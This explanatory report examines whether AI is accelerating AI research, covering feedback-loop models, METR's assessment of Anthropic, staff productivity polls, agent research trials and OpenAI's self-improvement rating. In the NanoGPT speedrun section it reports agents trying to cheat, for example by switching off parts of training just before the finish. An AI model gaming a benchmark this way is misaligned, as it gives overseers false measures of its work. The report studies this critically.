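The same kind of arithmetic applies when AI can improve only part of a system. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each using half the computing power. If AI makes one of them need 100 times less computing power, the total falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven progress of this kind to cause "growth spurts", which end when the part that hasn't improved becomes the bottleneck. There can also be a limit to how much a process can improve. Software that already uses its chips at 50% of their potential can become at most twice as fast.

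A feedback loop with people in it can still be fast and harmful. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year. Even if progress then stopped accelerating, governments would have little time to respond.

Keeping people in the loop does not necessarily weaken the feedback. Burtsev's model includes the fraction of AI's potential contribution that passes testing and is used in the next system. This fraction can be high when people check the work efficiently, and low when a fully autonomous system produces work that fails its tests.

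### Computing power for experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Software progress can multiply the number of AI researchers without adding chips, so a company could end up with millions of researchers waiting to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether research labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a company with more researchers can get by with fewer experiments, because the researchers can plan better to avoid useless ones and replace some large ones with small tests. If they are complements, extra researchers help little without extra chips, just as extra bakers help little in a bakery with one oven.

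Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily computing power can replace labor. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. If a company responds by increasing its computing power per employee by more than 1%, the elasticity is above one and labor and computing power are substitutes. If the increase is less than 1%, they are complements.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the speed of software improvement as proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of the software and F is the research effort that labour and chips produce together. The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. As software gets better, a given percentage improvement becomes easier to find if φ is above one and harder if φ is below one.

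If labour and chips are substitutes, an explosion requires φ + λ to be above one, or equivalently, the returns to research, λ ÷ (1 − φ), to be above one. If they are complements, a fixed number of chips limits F however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires φ itself to be above one, so that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. But in that case human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so they think the elasticity largely determines whether a software explosion is possible.

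They tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. In the simplest version of the model, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and chips look like strong substitutes.

But leading models also became much larger, and researchers may need large experiments to learn about large models. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which experiments must be close to the size of the leading models. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero would make labour and experiments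 almost perfect complements.

So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on what researchers need from their chips, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company in every year used one third as much for research as for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run stayed constant, which they admit could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. The two figures may not count the same things, but they show how little outsiders know about the computing power used for research, which is an important input.

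Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could run an experiment, randomly giving some teams more staff and others more chips. That would be expensive, so companies could instead ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

A shortage of chips could also limit progress by restricting the size of training runs. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past software improvements have worked much better on large training runs than on small ones. In an extreme case, a better training method would bring no benefit until the company had enough chips to use it. If so, AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips would soon have many excellent methods that nobody could use. Another interpretation, more favorable to acceleration, is that companies found methods suited to large runs because they kept building larger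 runs, and would find methods suited to smaller runs if they had to.

Training data could also be a limit, especially in subjects where answers can't be checked. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI will probably need new methods before it can learn from as little data as people do.

Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training. The 49% is therefore the share of draws with an explosion if those shortages don't slow progress. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, the 49% is much too high.

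### How close is the loop to running away?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this question with existing data. They multiply three effects: the returns to research, which they take to be about one; how much AI ability rises when software becomes more efficient; and how much research effort rises when AI ability does. If the product is above one, acceleration sustains itself.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI tests into one score. On this scale, the condition holds if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to the newer model alone would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

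Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives an estimated gain of about 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, the gain over those 16 points would have had to be more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

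This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and faster engineering does not speed up research as a whole by the same amount. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and if newer models help research more than older ones did, the latest figure may be higher. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

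The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a guest post on Noahpinion in September 2026, he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. As Noahpinion summarises his case, AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, each gain in ability should bring a smaller speed-up than the last, and further progress will take exponentially more computing power and money. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

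A loop that needs to grow from 9% to 15% is short by a factor of only about 1.7, so Naam's gap is three to six times as large. Much of the difference could come from how much AI really helps. If Claude actually multiplied research productivity by 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points, rather than by four, the loop would also fall short of the threshold by a factor of 5 to 10 under Cunningham and colleagues' condition. The actual speed-up from AI is therefore the most useful thing to measure. Neither estimate shows that the gap will last, because the strength of the loop can change with each new model.

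Ord and Burtsev do not estimate how close current systems are to the threshold. Ord warns that behaviour near it is extremely sensitive to small differences, while measurements of AI ability are rough. Most estimates of r, for example, are close enough to one that an ordinary measurement error would change the predicted outcome from a runaway to a fade.

A company whose software loop is too weak can also keep accelerating by buying more chips. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power to make the next model better. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can make up for a weak software loop. It is slower than the software loop and vulnerable to local politics. Opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

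Acceleration could also be "narrow". AI might keep getting better at making software more efficient, and at other tasks with checkable answers, while improving much less at the rest of what people do. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. It would meet the condition for a runaway in software but affect the economy much less.

These models take inputs such as the amount of research, the number of chips, the delay between improvements and the difficulty of the next discovery. None has a term for agency or intent, so an economist could fill in every input without knowing whether the AI systems had goals of their own or whether the people running them wanted an explosion. In these models, even perfectly obedient tools would produce a runaway loop if the feedback were strong enough.

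Intentions can affect how strong the feedback is, for example if a company limits the chips its AI researchers may use. Greater autonomy can raise the share of research that AI does, but it doesn't guarantee that the loop will run away. Naam describes several stages in which AI systems improve themselves with less and less human help and still face diminishing returns.

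## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

The most thorough measurement so far covers a single company, Anthropic. METR staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether its progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because it uses AI heavily in its own research. METR calls the estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

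The figure describes how fast the company's models improve, not how fast its staff work. Writing code eight times faster does not make research eight times faster. Nor does speeding up research speed up model improvement by the same factor, because models also get better when the company trains them with more chips. Claims about speed-ups often differ because some refer to coding, some to research and others to model improvement.

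### What METR measured

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and analysed a large amount of internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, lists what METR saw, including test scores for unreleased models, the history of improvements in training methods, computing power used for training, staff numbers, lines of code and spending on AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

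The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Much of this depends on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and which finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi notes that, based on the released models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

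METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, was not the cause. The computing power Anthropic used to train its models did not grow faster than before. This finding doesn't cover the chips that researchers use for experiments, which could also have contributed.

METR also looked for anything that would stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of new ideas, data, or chips for training or experiments. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but it is not confident in this result because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. The result is also weak evidence about the extreme case in which AI improves software with a fixed number of chips. Anthropic can keep buying chips, which might hide a bottleneck that would stop progress if it couldn't.

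### How much of the gain comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That means 80% of the increase in pace, not 80% of the research or of Anthropic's progress. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, the increase is 0.9 and AI's share of it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

Both numbers in this calculation are uncertain. The table shows how far AI alone would have raised the pace under different assumptions.

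| New pace, relative to the old | If AI supplied half of the gain | If AI supplied 80% of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 times | 2.00 | 2.60 |

"Speed-up" here means the pace of progress with AI divided by what the pace would be without it. By METR's central estimates, Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace and would be moving at 1.18 times that pace without AI, so the speed-up is 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6. This assumes that the old pace would otherwise have continued. If discoveries are getting harder to make, Anthropic's human researchers might have slowed down without AI, and the speed-up would be larger. METR would have found a large acceleration surprising because it had expected diminishing returns to make one difficult.

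The other causes probably mattered most at the start. METR thinks they played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. A new training method, for example, can speed up the whole field without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether straight lines or upward-bending curves better predicted results left out of the fit. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Such models already existed during much of METR's baseline period, so their arrival can't by itself explain what happened after October 2025.

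Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Ajeya Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version. Her article, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), still treats the finding as the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

### Reasons to doubt the figure

If tests understated how fast Anthropic's earlier models were improving, the ratio of the new rate to the old one would be too high. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, giving a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier models were really improving by 13 points a year, the ratio would be about 1.5.

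The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which is some sign of this problem. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considers. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across all the reasonable methods METR tried. This range is a better guide to the uncertainty than the confidence interval, which depends on one method being right.

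The index is also skewed towards work that is easy to check. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani note METR's concern that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not extend to "messy" ones. That would be the "narrow" acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues considered more likely in the near term.

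Other problems could make the estimate too low. Models increasingly answer nearly every question in Anthropic's tests correctly, so a better model can hardly score higher. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are also getting harder to measure. METR adds that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects, and that some growth rates seem to have increased again recently.

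The redactions are a more serious obstacle for anyone outside the two organisations. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could say only that Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on what was missing. The conclusions did depend on the missing material, which included most of the evidence METR found most informative, such as estimates of progress in training methods and details of possible bottlenecks. Even the full evidence had several plausible interpretations, and members of METR's team disagreed about it.

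Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says publishing what is driving the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap. The concern is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public. McCandlish says many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

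METR took no payment for the assessment, but it needs companies to keep giving it access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect this. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Both facts are reasons to want a second group to repeat the exercise, preferably at another company, though neither gives much reason to think that METR distorted its conclusions.

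### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express adds that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and a gain for one person doesn't translate directly into a gain for the company. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, partly because its own research (METR, 2026) had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

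In a separate METR (2026) survey, answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. The median estimate was that AI made participants three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Both estimates could be right, because much of what people do faster with AI may be work they would not have bothered to do without it. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. METR's own staff gave some of the lowest estimates, which METR takes as a tentative reason to doubt the others.

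Records of finished work don't rely on memory, but they have other problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure is still informative because, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that researchers' total output more than doubled.

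In one such model, output is the product of coding and other work, each raised to the power of its share of the job. If coding is half the job, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. The assumption about quality is the weak point, because AI systems can easily produce long programs where a person would have written a short one. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

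### From faster researchers to faster progress

A 12-fold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be true. Cotra works backwards from the company's progress to the gain researchers would need to produce it.

Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power kept growing at the same rate, doubling total progress would require methods to contribute three units a year, which means improving three times as fast. If methods used to supply two-thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

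Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of the product of researchers' labour and the chips used for experiments. Without extra chips, doubling the output then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She raises that estimate to perhaps ten because researchers have already been working at the faster pace for months and have used up some of the easier discoveries. A tenfold gain in labour would be like giving every researcher ten working days for each calendar day.

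Cotra is surprised by how well her calculation agrees with the staff polls. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because her result depends heavily on how much she assumes chips matter, and the polls are hardly evidence at all. If labour and experiments were almost perfect complements, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, even unlimited labour could not have doubled progress without more experiments. Either that estimate is wrong for Anthropic, or much of the gain came from something besides faster researchers.

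Some observers had already thought a smaller number was too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fourfold gain, taken literally, means Anthropic would value its AI systems as much as having employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. The author thought this very unlikely, and would have expected advanced AI much sooner if it were true. METR's estimate and Cotra's arithmetic together imply a gain at least as large. If that isn't credible, the index probably exaggerates the acceleration, or AI caused less of it.

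### Test scores against research tasks

Earlier estimates were lower, but they had been rising. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as without it. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report with a central estimate of a speedup just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

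According to thezvi, the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. thezvi also recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The August and November figures are closer than they sound because Anthropic was comparing its research with what it would be without AI, while METR's headline figure compares the company's progress with its own past progress. On Anthropic's comparison, METR's central numbers give a speed-up of about 1.6, which is also less than two.

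They fit less easily with Naam's estimate, also from September, that the loop was 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. That estimate would fit a 30 to 60% rise in researchers' productivity. If AI accounts for most of a doubling in progress, productivity must have risen considerably more than that, and Naam overestimated the gap, at least for Anthropic. This doesn't resolve his doubts about whether gains in test scores carry over to research.

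METR's own findings seem at first to support those doubts, because AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, although some described "signs of life" in fully autonomous work. Someone who judged only by what AI can do alone would therefore expect a modest effect on research, not the doubling of progress that the index implies.

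Both readings can be right, because an AI system that cannot finish a research project alone can still do most of the work. For example, if people still had to do a fifth of every project, research could run up to five times as fast. The speed of research therefore depends more on which parts of the work people still do than on whether AI can complete any project without them. Tests of fully autonomous research miss this gain, although they may be a better guide to how far the acceleration can go.

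Another approach is to count discoveries instead of relying on tests or self-reports. In an August 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate of discovery. Discoveries are closer to the purpose of research than test scores are. But public records omit what companies don't publish, so they are poorly suited to detecting an acceleration inside a company like Anthropic, whose most productive models and methods are secret.

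There is less evidence of this kind about other companies. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used by AI coding systems had grown 100-fold, but that measures how much AI it uses, not how much faster its models improve. Adding other developers' models lowered METR's estimate, so the industry as a whole may not have doubled its pace.

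### Why one doubling is not yet a runaway

If Anthropic kept improving its models at twice the old rate indefinitely, that would matter a great deal, but it would not be an intelligence explosion, because the rate of progress would stay constant. For an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI has to speed up research by more than the one before.

A boost that stays the same size speeds up progress only temporarily. Under the returns-to-research formula, software efficiency depends on total research effort so far. Suppose that effort triples every year without AI, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, so that the total triples too. If AI then multiplies effort by four overnight and never helps more than that, the total grows ninefold in the first year. Without AI, that growth would take two years of tripling, so the company makes two years' progress in one, which is roughly what METR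 found.

In the second year, AI still multiplies effort by four, but the total effort so far already includes a year of boosted work. That total grows by a factor of only about 3.7, down from nine in the first year, and progress is 1.2 times as fast as it was before AI. The table compares this with a boost that grows enough to keep progress twice as fast as before AI.

| | Pace if AI's boost stays at 4 times | Boost needed by the end of the year to keep the pace at twice the old one |
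|---|---|---|
| First year | 2.0 times the old pace | 6 times |
| Second year | 1.2 times | 18 times |
| Third year | 1.05 times | 54 times |

The calculation leaves out growth in computing power for training and treats all research effort as interchangeable, so its exact numbers are not forecasts. It does show that a year of progress at double speed could follow from either of two kinds of AI boost. The boost may have been a large single step whose effect will soon fade, or it may be growing quickly, in which case progress could stay at the new pace or accelerate further.

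Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect the speedup to grow by default, since better AI should speed up researchers more. Her extrapolation, which she calls naive, has this growth compounding into superintelligence within a year. Thezvi similarly concludes that fully autonomous self-improvement may be less than a year away. METR, more cautiously, sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration because it found neither strong diminishing returns nor clear bottlenecks, but it warns that it may have missed important bottlenecks.

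There is some evidence that the boost is growing, but it is weak. METR thinks AI's share of the acceleration has increased, and some of the underlying growth rates may have risen again. Staff estimates of their own productivity gains rose from about sixfold to 12-fold within months. Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires productivity to rise by at least 15% for each point on the capabilities index, which means doubling about every five points. So even if the staff estimates were accurate, they would meet the condition only if the newer model scored no more than about five points above Mythos 5 on a comparable scale.

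Growth rates for several successive periods would be much more useful here than a better estimate for a single year. If AI's help is compounding, growth should be faster in the second half of the year than in the first, with no matching change in chips or staff. If AI's help came as a single step, growth should already be slowing. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress "in the coming weeks", and these growth rates would be the most valuable thing it could include.

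## Which parts of AI research still depend on people?

METR found that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. People must therefore still be doing work that AI cannot take over, and that work limits how fast the research can go. In the earlier example, a team suspects that more worked proofs in the training data would improve a model's reasoning. Testing this takes six steps, and AI does much more of the work in some steps than in others.

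| Step | What AI does now | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Suggests questions and searches earlier research | Decide which question deserves the time and the chips |
| Design an experiment | Proposes designs, and improves them if there is a score to aim for | Set the score, and notice when a design cannot answer the question |
| Write the code | Writes most of it | Review it, with AI's help |
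| Run the experiment | Starts the runs and repairs crashes | Grant access, and step in when an agent gets stuck |
| Judge the result | Compares scores and criticises drafts | Decide what to believe and when to give up |
| Decide what to train next | Carries out parts of the training | Choose the next model and approve each stage |

The division of work between people and AI varies by company and project, and much of the evidence for it comes from the companies themselves. Toner and colleagues complain that outsiders' knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

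### Writing the code and running it

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate reached 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, so the exact figure may be off.

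In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

People now mostly direct and review this work, and reviewing has become a bottleneck because Claude produces code faster than staff can read it. Anthropic now also has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, and calculates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public website.

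### Experiments that end in a score

As a small research exercise, Anthropic asks each new model to make the same AI training code run as fast as possible without changing what it does. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the original code four times faster. These gains depend heavily on how inefficient the code was to begin with, so they don't show how much faster real training could become.

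METR tried a similar task in which most of the inefficiency had already been removed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR started its agents from the contest's 78th record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

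The human volunteers needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, worth roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. An agent achieves more than a person for the same money only up to a certain budget, which METR calls the agent's "expenditure horizon". The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, while the volunteers' work on the whole contest was worth about $250,000.

The estimate of human cost is very uncertain because it comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses. The contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, which suggests that much of the work of research is finding out which ideas to drop. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but most only adjusted settings. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

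Agents have done better on a newer problem. In April 2026, Anthropic had a group of them work on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing power.

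The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Still, the project shows that AI can design useful experiments when it can use a score to judge whether the last one worked.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such a number in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They obtained two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an agent a central question from each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is being used on data that differs from its training data.

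The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, additional credit for chips, and web access. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions.

Reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They found the data and experiments poorly chosen, the conclusions unsupported and the writing very hard to follow. In the second project, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

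The agents needed very little help with the engineering. They repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made a forecast had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the researchers' own early approaches.

The agents struggled when those ideas failed. One had planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours. The other considered six approaches and dismissed them all within 14 hours on little evidence. It never looked for a seventh, though it had 110 hours left. In about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended accepting a paper. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, where a person might have started again. Both stopped with more than half of their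 credit for the model unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, and saw most of the same failures. Sol found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had mostly relied on artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

In one respect, these agents behaved better than those in the speedrun. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper more convincing. The agents started with bold claims and withdrew them when the results were negative.

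Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that an intelligence explosion is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest models, and six days is much less time than the human researchers had. But the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments, not their number, so more time might only have made the papers longer without fixing their faults.

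### How much of the work does AI lead?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate comes from an index that rates work on a scale of autonomy levels. "Leading" means level 4, at which Claude still works under human supervision.

The ratings came from Anthropic's own models and could be biased, since AI reviewers can be too generous. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' reviewing tool mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the human experts rejected outright. But if the rater was equally generous throughout, its generosity alone could not explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

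AI's share also depends on what counts as work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors in Anthropic's software. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years, so presumably nobody would have done it. If the index includes jobs like this, AI's share could rise without people handing over any decisions.

OpenAI made a comparable claim the same month in a post called *Research acceleration*. It said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities".

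According to Help Net Security, a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, so agents must have successfully completed fewer than half of all such tasks on their own. "Intern" therefore seems about right for a system that can do useful work on a clear assignment but often needs help to finish it.

Ordinary programmers divide the work in much the same way. In a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Anthropic found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

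### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the company's rules for dangerous AI abilities, and AI self-improvement is one of the three areas it tracks. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a "High" ability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a "Critical" one could open up unprecedented routes. Models that reach High need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

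OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reached High if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reached Critical if it could fully automate AI research, which meant either outperforming human research scientists or producing a new generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI may have revised the wording since.

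A very helpful tool could reach the High threshold, as defined in 2025, because the definition doesn't require a system to work alone or choose its own goals. The definition also compares the system to an engineer, whose job is mainly to build and run experiments that somebody else has chosen.

In November 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for self-improvement, the first time a model it released publicly had received one. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the new models' risk ratings with wider monitoring and stricter filters. thezvi lists the five tests that OpenAI used for self-improvement:

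- Find out why an OpenAI research experiment failed, using its code and records.
- Write a small program that does a calculation faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip.
- Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a given accuracy, as in the NanoGPT speedrun.
- Improve an already trained model on a given task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power.
- Train a model on competition data and make predictions that OpenAI ranks against reference solutions.

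thezvi calls the NanoGPT result "a huge jump" and takes it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from giving little help on a task to giving a great deal. METR's cost comparison is therefore probably out of date, because it tested much older models. Kirgis and colleagues also mention an experiment in which the company Prime Intellect reported that agents had beaten its human baseline on a NanoGPT task by searching through many training setups.

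The tests all have a correct answer or a score, and none measures whether an experiment was worth running. They are good evidence that Astra can do the work of a research engineer, but weak evidence about its judgement. They also don't directly measure how much Astra helps OpenAI's researchers, which is what the 2025 threshold was about. thezvi thinks the tests don't give a great picture on their own, but are good enough when combined with what OpenAI has learned from using the model internally.

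GPT-6.2 Sol did not get a High rating, though OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it comes within half a point of Astra on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost. thezvi writes that the gap between the two models on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index is also very small. AI's ability to help with research seems to be growing gradually, so the rating may reflect where OpenAI set the threshold more than a sudden change in what AI can do.

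### Choosing the aim or approving the result

People chose the overall aim in all of these cases. Anthropic's staff picked the problem of supervising a stronger model, human researchers wrote the two NeurIPS questions, and OpenAI's staff set its research priorities. This supports the objector's claim that AI systems get their goals from their operators, and it makes the most literal kind of accident, in which a system starts improving itself unasked, seem unlikely. But it does not prevent accidents caused by misjudgement or competition, because in those accidents people do decide to automate the research.

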